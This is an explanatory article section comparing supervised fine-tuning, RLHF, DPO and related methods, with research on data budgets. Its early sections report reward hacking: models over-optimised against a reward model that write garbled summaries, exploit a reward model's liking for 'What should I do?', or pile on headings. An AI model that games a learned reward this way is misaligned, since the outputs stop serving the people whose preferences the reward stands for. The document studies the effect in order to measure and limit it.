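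Showing annotators only the passage being summarized made judging feasible but hid some mistakes. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the model wrote that he was asking to marry her. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wanted a dance. An annotator could not have corrected the error from the passage alone, and might have preferred the wrong summary because it was more specific.

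### When higher scores mean worse answers

Even when annotators judge well, reinforcement learning uses the reward model's estimate of their judgements, so training for high scores will also favour summaries that the reward model overrates. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several models against one of their earlier reward models, with different strengths of KL penalty. People liked the summaries more after a little optimisation, but less as it continued. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

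One post was by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, and its over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". All eight published examples contain three question marks in a row, the words "negatively effecting" and a plea such as "pls halp". They still give the rough gist of each post. The model that wrote them had a KL divergence of about 250 from the SFT model, compared with 14 and 18 for the project's two final models.

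The researchers also found such weaknesses in their final reward models. The smaller one usually scored a human summary higher after they added "What should I do?" to the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Requests for advice were common in the training posts, so the model had probably learned to treat the question as a sign of a good summary. When an improvement made a summary shorter, the larger model was less reliable than people at preferring the improved version.

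Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall more precisely. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against those, and tracked the true score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gain in true quality:

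$$\text{best-of-}N:\; d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the reward model. For best-of-N, the gain is greatest at $d = a/2b$ and disappears at $d = a/b$. Since $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, quadrupling the divergence from its best value doubles $d$ and leaves the answers no better than the original ones. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

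Random error in the scores explains only part of this. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better in quality, because the other point is error. Optimisation therefore improves quality by half as much as it raises the score, but it never makes answers worse on average. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently, for example if they are larger for answers unlike any that the reward model learned from.

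Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak in true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and going over the same data four times did not help. The KL penalty acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from its starting point but did not improve true quality at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their training settings.

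Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse. The model with 81 headings is an extreme case. Its comparisons showed that three headings were better than two, but not when to stop adding them.

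### How much more comparisons can buy

More comparisons allow more optimisation before quality falls, but the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which each possible answer has an independent quality drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the model move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement is at most

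$$s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The part with $M$ arises because a set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Even a developer who knew the exact quality of every relevant answer could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of $n$ draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of $\log n$. Increasing the relevant comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

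The formula also suggests how far to let the model move. If $K$ is much smaller than the logarithm, the developer wastes some of the comparisons. If $K$ is much larger, the extra movement can't improve the model further and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's choices, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The highest true quality closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of choices. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain, but on either curve each doubling of the data brought only a small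 gain.

The experiment selected from answers that a fixed model had already written and did not train the model on the results. In the proof, the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, and a comparison gives no information about answers outside the dataset. Real reward models generalise to new answers, and developers can collect new comparisons after each round of training, when the model's typical answer has already improved. The limit therefore applies most directly to a single batch of comparisons, and nobody has yet shown how much repeated batches can add.

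## Does the advantage come from the data or from the training method?

Both the data and the training method contribute. Given the same comparisons, a language model improves more when developers first train a reward model and use it to score the language model's own answers than when they fit the language model to the comparisons directly. Methods that extract a reward from demonstrations also tend to beat plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), though usually by less. On problems with checkable answers, SFT can match reinforcement learning if there are enough suitable answers to copy.

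The effects of the data and the training method are easy to confuse because developers usually pair demonstrations with imitation and comparisons with reinforcement learning. An experiment that tests SFT against RLHF therefore changes both the data and the method. Other pairings make it possible to change one at a time.

| Data | Fit the model to the data directly | Learn a reward, then train towards it |
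|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | SFT | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Comparisons | DPO | RLHF |

### An information puzzle

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from the bottom row of this table. Methods that use a reward model and newly generated answers (online methods, such as RLHF) have usually beaten methods that use only the fixed dataset (offline methods, such as DPO). One might expect DPO to do at least as well as RLHF, because the two steps it skips add no information about people's preferences. Processing data can lose information but can't add any (a theorem called the data processing inequality), so a reward model can't contain more information about those preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. The answers that the language model then generates add none either, because they are scored by the reward model and not by a person.

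The researchers prove that, under ideal conditions, both routes lead to the same model. Leave out the reference model for simplicity. DPO then treats $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the reward of an answer and looks for the language model whose rewards best fit the comparisons. Reward modelling looks for the best-fitting reward function with the same loss. If the two searches cover the same set of functions, they find the same one, so the best reward is $\hat r(x, y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the model that DPO finds. The reinforcement learning stage, with a bonus for varied answers in place of the KL penalty, gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$:

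$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat r(x, y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x, y')}} = \hat\pi(y \mid x).$$

In the sock example, where the rewards are 0, ln 3 and ln 9, both routes give the false answer a probability of 1/13, the vague one 3/13 and the correct one 9/13. This result holds no matter how few comparisons there are, and a similar result holds with a reference model if the language model can represent the best solution exactly.

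The researchers then tested this on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's project, using open Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained both the offline and online models with DPO so that only the data would differ. The offline model trained on the human comparisons. For the online model, they built a reward model by adding a single layer to the same SFT model and training it on the same comparisons. The reward model ranked 25 new answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO.

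With the same settings and number of training steps, the online model's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline model's when GPT-4o judged the summaries. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller parts of the dataset. Online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, and it helped more than a second pass over the human comparisons.

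### Explanations that fell short

The advantage may arise because a model learns more from its own answers than from those of people or other models. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those answers come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so it is unclear what the model would learn from them. In principle, a developer could calculate the best model for a given reward without generating any answers.

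Another possible explanation is that offline training limits the model's drift from the reference model less well, because DPO measures that drift only on answers in the dataset. This probably matters, but the experiment used the same form of regularisation for both methods and the gap remained. In earlier studies, supplementing DPO with a KL penalty measured on the model's own answers did not fully close the gap.

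Extra data can also make a problem easier to solve without adding information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier even if it already had only one solution. The generated pairs might help in this way. If so, adding more of them should raise the win rate further, but it barely changed when the researchers nearly tripled the data by adding prompts.

They also tested whether reward models make better use of varied data. They replaced the human comparisons with a narrow set, in which the SFT model wrote every answer and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved the model already trained with DPO.

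The fifth explanation, that reward models judge unfamiliar answers better, turned out to be true but incomplete. A separate reward model was better at picking the best of many new answers than a language model whose own probabilities served as the reward, although both had started from the same model and trained on the same data. But the separate reward model was also better at predicting held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, which the fifth explanation doesn't account for. The researchers conclude that no single factor accounts for the whole gap, though several may contribute.

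### Why a judge may be easier to learn than a writer

They favour the generation-verification gap as the explanation, meaning that an output can be easier to check than to produce. To judge a finished route through a maze, for example, a model only needs to check that the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one it has to know which way to turn at every junction.

Writing is similar, because a language model's score for each token has to reflect the quality of the answers that could follow. A reward model scores only the finished answer. In DPO, the language model acts as its own reward model, so it has to learn how to choose each token directly from the comparisons. A separate reward model can learn a simpler rule from the same comparisons, and reinforcement learning then uses computation instead of more human data to work out the individual choices.

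Training through a simple reward model could improve results even though it adds no information to the comparisons. Many language models fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well. The reward model restricts the search to those that are best according to some simple rule, which helps if people's preferences follow such a rule.

The explanation mainly assumes that the rule for judging is simpler than the skill of writing, and that training needs fewer examples to find simple rules than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for both. The formal version also assumes that reinforcement learning reaches the best model for the reward without loss. Like ordinary reward modelling, it relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Swamy and colleagues consider unrealistic when the comparisons come from many people with different views.

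For summaries, the first assumption seems reasonable. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better.

The researchers then looked for tasks where the advantage of online training should disappear. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which involve so few choices that writing should be about as easy to learn as judging. Online training raised the win rate by only about one percentage point. In the other, the reward was the overlap between a summary and a particular human-written one. Judging this requires knowing the human summary, and a model that knows the summary can write it out. Online training brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

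Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations fit them too. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and less room for early mistakes to affect later words. A reward model without access to the human summary will estimate the overlap poorly, so any theory that requires an accurate reward model also predicts no gain. The "online" answers came from a single batch generated before training, so the experiment provides little evidence about generating new ones throughout training. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. The hypothesis predicts a larger advantage for reinforcement learning on long tasks with many steps, and no advantage with unlimited comparisons.

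### Copying only the winners

A developer who has comparisons could throw away the losing answers and use the winners as demonstrations. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* that RLHF is itself a way of imitating the winners, so in theory this might be enough.

They imagine a model that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r}$ and rescales the results, and they train it to imitate the winning answers. Its loss on a winner $y_w$, apart from a constant, is

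$$-r(x, y_w) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)}.$$

If the two answers in the pair stand in for all possible answers, each weighted one half, this becomes the ordinary reward-model loss. On this view, SFT on the winners and RLHF have the same target and differ only because a real model can't match it perfectly. SFT spreads probability over every kind of answer in the data, including rare and poor ones, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on the answers with the highest rewards.

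Replacing all possible answers with two makes a large difference, however. In the sock example, the reference model gives the false answer 60% of the time, the vague one 30% and the correct one 10%. If annotators compare random pairs of its answers, the correct answer is the winner in

$$0.1^2 + 2(0.1)(0.3)(0.75) + 2(0.1)(0.6)(0.9) \approx 16\%$$

of cases. A model that imitates the winners perfectly is therefore right 16% of the time. RLHF with the same preferences and $\beta = 1$ raises the figure to 37.5%. The false answer wins often simply because it appears often, and only the losing answers show that it also loses often.

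### Rewards learned from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to demonstrations. It infers a reward under which the demonstrators' answers score well, and trains the model to score well on that reward. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared this method with SFT in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Their main method adds one term to the SFT loss. Let $V_t$ be the estimated value of the position before token $t$, calculated from the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens. The loss for each demonstrated token is

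$$-\log p_t + \lambda\,\big(V_t + \log p_t - \gamma V_{t+1}\big)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts the value of later positions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the new term. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary SFT. Since $V_t + \log p_t$ is simply the raw score of the demonstrated token, the extra term pulls that score towards the value of the position the token leads to. Information about later parts of the answer can then influence earlier choices, even though the model trains only on the demonstrations.

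The researchers fine-tuned T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, and a small PaLM 2 model, on tasks such as summarisation, translation and school mathematics. The new loss improved performance slightly and made the answers more varied, which was the larger gain. It helped most with small datasets and long answers. On the smallest sets of news summaries, results got worse with SFT as it began to overfit, but not with the new method.

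Adding the model's own answers to the training data made its answers more varied but hardly improved accuracy. The researchers suggest that practice on its own mistakes doesn't teach a language model to undo them, because it can't take back a token. Generating answers was also slow. For the largest T5 model, an update took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for SFT, and generating a batch of answers took another 1.82.

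The method also produced a usable reward. For Reddit summaries, the reward's rank correlation with a standard measure of word overlap with the reference was 0.64, while a reward taken from the SFT model had a correlation of about zero. For mathematics, the method's reward had a correlation of only 0.17, probably because the measure there depended entirely on the final number. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model something about how to judge answers, but the reward is less informative when quality depends on one small part of the answer.

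#### Self-imitation

Self-imitation methods use the model's own answers as negative examples. SPIN, published in 2024, runs DPO with each demonstration as the winner and an answer from the model as the loser. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with a simplified loss, the average update is the same as in SFT. This is because lowering the probability of answers sampled at random from the model amounts to giving every answer the same negative reward, which can't favour one answer over another. Any benefit over SFT must therefore come from the full loss weighting some pairs more than others.

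Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, train the model to distinguish demonstrations from its own earlier answers. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the demonstrators give it to how often the model does. If demonstrators reject the premise about socks 90% of the time and the model does so 10% of the time, the reward for rejecting it is ln 9. If they make the false claim 5% of the time and the model does so 60% of the time, the reward for making it is −ln 12.

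The researchers report better results than SFT and SPIN in coding, mathematics and following instructions. On some benchmarks the method even beat DPO, which used preference labels. But multiplying the model's old probabilities by these ratios gives the demonstrators' probabilities, 90% and 5%. A perfect version of the method could therefore do no better than perfect imitation, and it can beat SFT only because neither method is perfect in practice.

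### One reward from both kinds of data

Standard RLHF does not use the demonstrations to train the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, train a reward model on both demonstrations and preference comparisons. They alternate between improving the language model with the current reward model and updating the reward model. Each update raises the scores of demonstrations relative to the language model's latest answers, and the scores of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

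They show why joint training can help when one kind of data is scarce. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and 900 of 1,000 demonstrations give A. There are only four comparisons, and B wins three of them. RLHF in effect multiplies the odds from the two sources, 9 to 1 and 1 to 3, which gives 3 to 1, so the model answers A 75% of the time. Four noisy judgements have moved it far from the 90% in the demonstrations. Joint training adds the counts instead, which gives A a probability of (900 + 1)/(1,000 + 4), or about 90%.

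This is an advantage only if both kinds of data measure the same thing. If the 900 demonstrators share a misconception that the experts' comparisons correct, the correction has almost no effect in joint training.

With Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, joint training earned higher scores than RLHF with a separate public reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it did better than RLHF and DPO on six standard benchmarks. The reward model also improved, especially at judging reasoning. However, joint training keeps updating its reward model on the language model's latest answers, while standard RLHF usually trains the reward model once. Some of the gain may come from those updates rather than the demonstrations. In the Pythia experiments, the demonstrations were preferred answers from a comparison dataset, so those experiments didn't test whether people who write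 answers contribute something that people who compare them don't.

### Refined answers and on-policy data

The source of the demonstrations can matter even when the training method stays the same. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to describe the most important flaw in a model's summary of a Reddit post. The model wrote five new versions using this feedback and chose the one that best addressed it. The researchers used the chosen versions as demonstrations.

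The same annotators also wrote their own summaries of the 5,000 posts. Evaluators preferred these to the original posters' summaries 72% of the time. The annotators' summaries addressed the most important flaw in the model's draft 74% of the time, even when written from scratch, compared with 57% for the refined versions.

The researchers then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each kind of summary and measured how often evaluators preferred its output to a human-written summary.

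| Source of 5,000 training summaries | Preferred to a human summary |
|---|---|
| Model's first drafts | 27.3% |
| Human annotators | 28.9% |
| Model's refined versions | 31.3% |

The refined versions also did better with smaller training sets. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so their 2.4-point lead over the human summaries is weak evidence that they were better training data. It is stronger evidence that they were not much worse, despite their lower quality.

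A likely reason is that the refined summaries were easier for GPT-3 to learn. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 gave them a higher probability than the human-written ones. GPT-3 fine-tuned on 1,000 refined summaries also predicted new refined summaries better than GPT-3 fine-tuned on 1,000 human-written summaries predicted new human-written ones. A demonstration very different from what the model would write may mostly teach it unfamiliar wording, while a corrected version of its own draft changes less, so the model may learn more about the correction itself.

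These summaries were not strictly on-policy, because a related model, FeedME, wrote them and plain GPT-3 learned from them. Closeness to the model also doesn't explain all the results, since fine-tuning on the refined versions moved GPT-3 further from its starting point than fine-tuning on human summaries did, which surprised the researchers. Consistency may also matter, because one model wrote all the refined versions, while many annotators with different styles wrote the human ones. Even FeedME's uncorrected drafts were nearly as useful as the human summaries.

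Comparisons still improved the summaries. When the researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the model fine-tuned on refined summaries, evaluators preferred the chosen summary to a human-written one 50.8% of the time. Generating 64 summaries for every request takes a lot of compute, but the large gain suggests that the two kinds of feedback provided different information.

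### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues found that performance on unfamiliar versions of an arithmetic card game and a navigation task kept falling as SFT continued, according to an October 2026 survey by Yu and colleagues. Maggie Huan and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics made models worse at general tasks, while reinforcement learning on mathematics brought gains that carried over to other kinds of reasoning.

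Yu and colleagues also describe considerable evidence on the other side, with SFT generalising better when it used longer worked solutions, better data, stronger base models and enough training. In one study, performance on unfamiliar tasks first fell and then recovered, so stopping early would have led to the opposite conclusion. Another study found a rise followed by a fall, perhaps because it used different tasks. With sufficiently varied prompts, SFT on worked solutions generalised better than reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues suggest that poor results may reflect the training conditions rather than a limit of SFT. They also warn that bugs in training software had produced some of the reported gains over the usual recipe of SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

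In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) point out that earlier comparisons often gave reinforcement learning far more data than SFT. In their own set-up, reinforcement learning generated eight answers to each mathematics problem, while SFT would normally get one correct answer. They trained Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with each method and tested it on mathematics and twelve general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the general tasks.

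SFT on one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 in all, did about as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics but worse on the general tasks. The researchers then gave SFT as many correct answers to each problem as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000 in total, which closed most of the gap. When they also included incorrect answers, to match all 138,000 that reinforcement learning had used, SFT generalised about as well as reinforcement learning. Incorrect answers may help because they often contain correct steps.

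How well SFT generalised also depended on which model wrote the answers. With one answer per problem, SFT generalised better from answers by the model trained with reinforcement learning than from answers by a model twice its size. Mixing answers from both worked better still. At full scale, SFT on a mixture with 90% of the answers from the smaller model and 10% from the larger one generalised better than reinforcement learning.

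The researchers think large datasets help because they include unusual ways to solve a problem. Another model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, and larger training sets contained more of the rare ones. Models trained on the larger sets used rare methods more often on questions outside mathematics, and correctly answered more questions with them.

They support this with a proof about a very simple one-layer network. SFT copies the methods in proportion to how often they appear in the data, while reinforcement learning rewards every correct method equally, and the network learns them all equally well. But this network starts out equally likely to use each method. A real base model is more likely to use some methods than others, and equal rewards under a KL penalty would leave the correct methods in their original proportions.

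These experiments suggest that the difference between the two update rules is small, but they do not show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, since it produced the model that wrote most of the best training data. Reinforcement learning may help mainly by finding useful answers, which SFT can then copy.

Answer format may also account for some of the apparent difference in generalisation. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten choices per question, the model fine-tuned on one answer per problem from the larger Qwen model scored 1.1%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. Because 1.1% is far below what guessing would achieve, the fine-tuned model had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the scoring program could read.

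Most of the studies in this dispute reward answers that a program can check, which limits what they show about human preferences. A program can mark 138,000 solutions at almost no cost, and it is almost always correct when it marks a final number as right. Human comparisons are more expensive and less reliable. Swamy and colleagues' explanation also depends on having to learn the rule for judging answers from examples, a step that experiments with checkable answers leave out. Their own test with human comparisons still favoured reinforcement learning.

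No program can check qualities such as tact, so before SFT on a model's own answers, someone would have to pick out the good ones. Picking them takes the same kind of human judgement as comparing answers, even if the model then learns from the chosen answers by imitation.

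## How should a fixed budget be divided between the two?

In tests so far, the best plan for a budget of a few thousand examples has been to collect some demonstrations first and use most of the rest of the budget for comparisons. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did better. The exact split often matters less than one might expect, as long as it includes some demonstrations.

### Five splits and a thousand training runs

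Much of the evidence comes from *Balancing the Budget*, for which Raghavendra and colleagues carried out over 1,000 training runs. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. They trained separately for each task, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget, and comparisons the rest. For example, with a budget of 10,000 examples and 25% demonstrations, they trained a model with SFT on 2,500 demonstrations and then with DPO on 7,500 comparisons.

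With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. A few hundred comparisons contain little information, and Gao and colleagues also found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write sonnets from only 131 examples. SFT on all of them scored 41.75 on a measure of overlap with real sonnets. Using half for SFT and half to make comparisons scored 41.74, so the comparisons only made up for the missing demonstrations.

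As budgets grew, datasets with a larger share of comparisons did better, and Raghavendra and colleagues suggest about three comparisons for every demonstration. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, a dataset of 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons did about as well as one of 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, even though the second was four times as large and had more of both.

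In mathematics, repeated problems may be part of the reason. The demonstrations used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with only about 7,500 for training, so 15,000 demonstrations would have had to include multiple solutions to the same problems. The comparisons used problems from another dataset, which added variety.

### The cold-start problem

When Raghavendra and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models, without any demonstrations, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all on any task, even with more comparisons. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics. They call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before applying DPO improved results by 15 to 20% on benchmarks such as GSM8K. Instruction following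 improved more gradually as demonstrations were added.

The researchers read 50 of the mathematics answers from each model to see what had changed. One problem asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels combined. The heels cost 33 and 66 dollars, so the answer is 104 dollars.

| Training | Answer to the boots problem | Average answer length (characters) |
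|---|---|---|
| None | "The boots cost $200", with no working | 289 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that repeat one line and never reach an answer | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Correct format, but subtracts the five dollars and gets 94 | 426 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Correct format and correct answer, 104 | 446 |

A single problem is weak evidence, but the average answer lengths show a similar pattern. Answers in the training data averaged 457 characters. The model trained on both demonstrations and comparisons came close to that average, while the model trained only on comparisons often gave rambling answers.

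Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the cold start to DPO's KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a base model that rarely writes out its working. Training on a few demonstrations first changes the model that DPO starts from.

The comparisons may also have contained little information about format. A model already trained on 1,000 demonstrations wrote both answers in each pair, so most pairs probably contrasted two step-by-step solutions. Such pairs can teach a model which working is correct, but they do little to teach it to show working instead of giving only a number. The mathematics runs "without demonstrations" also still depended on demonstrations, because the model that wrote their comparisons had been trained on them.

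Reinforcement learning can have a cold-start problem too, partly for a different reason. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The model earned a reward only if its work passed every test. They tried reinforcement learning from four starting points, and the one without SFT gave the worst results.

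In this kind of training, the model has to produce the successes it learns from. If it solves a task 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success, compared with 83% if it solves the task 20% of the time. When all eight attempts fail, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing about which was better.

The choice of demonstrations mattered as well as their number. Yao and colleagues compared two sets of 13,600 demonstrations, one covering a narrow range of skills and the other a wide range. Models trained on the two sets scored about the same after SFT, but the one trained on the wider range did much better after reinforcement learning. A developer who tests a model only after SFT could therefore choose the wrong demonstrations.

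This experiment did not hold the budget fixed, since the model without SFT had less training data. Yao and colleagues also write that stronger models can skip SFT if they already have the basic skills and follow instructions well. As base models improve, they will probably need fewer demonstrations for a cold start.

### When demonstrations cost more, or less

Raghavendra and colleagues count examples in their main experiments, which treats a demonstration and a comparison as costing the same. They then took their results for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and instruction following and recalculated the cost of each dataset at different prices, without training any new models.

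The table shows what 8,000 dollars would buy at the cost ratios considered, if the cheaper kind of example costs one dollar. The mixed dataset has three comparisons for every demonstration.

| Price of a demonstration : comparison | Demonstrations only | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 : 1 | 800 | 615 demonstrations + 1,846 comparisons |
| 5 : 1 | 1,600 | 1,000 demonstrations + 3,000 comparisons |
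| 2 : 1 | 4,000 | 1,600 demonstrations + 4,800 comparisons |
| 1 : 1 | 8,000 | 2,000 demonstrations + 6,000 comparisons |
| 1 : 5 | 8,000 | 500 demonstrations + 1,500 comparisons |

If a demonstration costs 5 dollars and a comparison costs 1 dollar, a developer with 8,000 dollars could buy 1,600 demonstrations, or 1,000 demonstrations and 3,000 comparisons. Mixed datasets began to do better at a much smaller size than this, so the mixed dataset is the natural choice. With only 800 dollars, the developer could buy 160 demonstrations, or 100 demonstrations and 300 comparisons. At that size, the results favour buying only demonstrations.

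If demonstrations cost a fifth as much as comparisons, the same budget buys only a quarter as many examples for the mixed dataset as for the one with demonstrations alone. Raghavendra and colleagues found that spending mainly on demonstrations made sense only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a comparison. At most of the prices they tried, it was better to buy some demonstrations and then spend more of the money on comparisons.

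A share of the examples can be very different from a share of the money. If a fraction $s$ of the examples are demonstrations, and each costs $\rho$ times as much as a comparison, the fraction of the money spent on demonstrations is

$$\frac{\rho s}{\rho s + 1 - s}.$$

When a demonstration costs five times as much as a comparison, demonstrations make up only 25% of the mixed dataset but take up 62.5% of the budget. "Mostly comparisons" in the results above therefore refers to the number of examples, and most of the money may still go to demonstrations.

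### How precise does the split need to be?

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for every split that performed nearly as well as the best one. They used the same four kinds of task and the same five splits, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples. On most tasks, the splits that reached at least 90% of the best split's score covered 55 to 75% of the possible range. That share generally grew with larger models, and in mathematics it also grew as demonstrations became more expensive.

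This is compatible with the finding that a good split can be worth four times as much data. Suppose the best split scores 70 and quadrupling the data adds five points. A split that scores 65 is then within 10% of the best, even though it would need four times as much data to catch up. A 10% tolerance is generous in a field where researchers often publish gains of a few points.

The choice of measure also affects the width of the range of near-best splits. For summarisation, Wang and colleagues used word overlap with a reference summary, which may not reflect differences in quality that a reader would notice. They also point out that a fixed percentage allows a larger absolute loss when the best score is higher, so the wider range for large models does not prove that those models are less sensitive to the split.

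Wang and colleagues suggest testing the five splits on the smallest model in a family, using the full budget planned for the large one. The developer then finds the range of splits that perform within 5% or 10% of the best and picks the middle. In the researchers' existing runs, the split chosen this way was also within tolerance of the best for the larger model in 94.3% of cases at 5%, and 97.1% at 10%. Searching on the small model takes less computing, but the developer must already have enough of both kinds of data to try every split, which is a problem if the aim is to decide what data to buy.

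*Balancing the Budget* tested only offline methods, DPO and a relative called KTO that learns from answers labeled individually as good or bad. Wang and colleagues found similar patterns with reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, though their results were noisier. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones, and both trained and tested each model on a single kind of task. A developer who wants a general assistant has to divide the budget among hundreds of skills, some of which may get only a few dozen examples.

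Some of the labels in *Balancing the Budget* were also unlike those a developer would buy from annotators. GPT-4o annotated the mathematics data and judged the finished models on summarisation and helpfulness, so its preferences could have influenced both the training and the results. For helpfulness, the researchers made both kinds of data from existing rated answers. The best-rated answer to each prompt served as a demonstration, and the best and worst formed a comparison, so the gap in quality within each pair was probably larger than usual.

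In mathematics, even the best split improved modestly on SFT alone. The large gain from fixing the cold start is relative to using comparisons alone, so it shows the value of the first few demonstrations more than the value of comparisons.

### The source of the labels and the training method

Some of the same researchers later compared human and synthetic labels at equal cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) assumed that a human comparison cost $1.30 and calculated that a synthetic one cost one to two cents. They used the winning answer in each pair as a demonstration for SFT and then the whole pair for DPO, so they bought no separate demonstrations. However, Raghavendra and colleagues had kept the prompts for the two stages separate because reusing them gave worse results in early experiments.

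With synthetic data, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters made most of their gains in the first few hundred dollars of spending, then levelled off or got slightly worse. A thousand dollars bought only 769 human comparisons, which barely improved the models. On helpfulness, human data gave better results than synthetic data for two of the three models, but only at 13,000 dollars. Human data never matched synthetic data on summarisation. One Qwen model got worse at summarisation before it improved. A judge preferred its summaries to the reference 41% of the time before training, 20% after 230 human comparisons and 52% after 10,000.

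The judge was another language model, which may have favoured the style of synthetic answers, but on a small sample it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. Banerjee and colleagues also tried dividing 13,000 dollars between human and synthetic data, and on average this did not beat the better source alone. For someone with a few hundred dollars, choosing a cheap and adequate source of labels probably matters more than finding the exact split.

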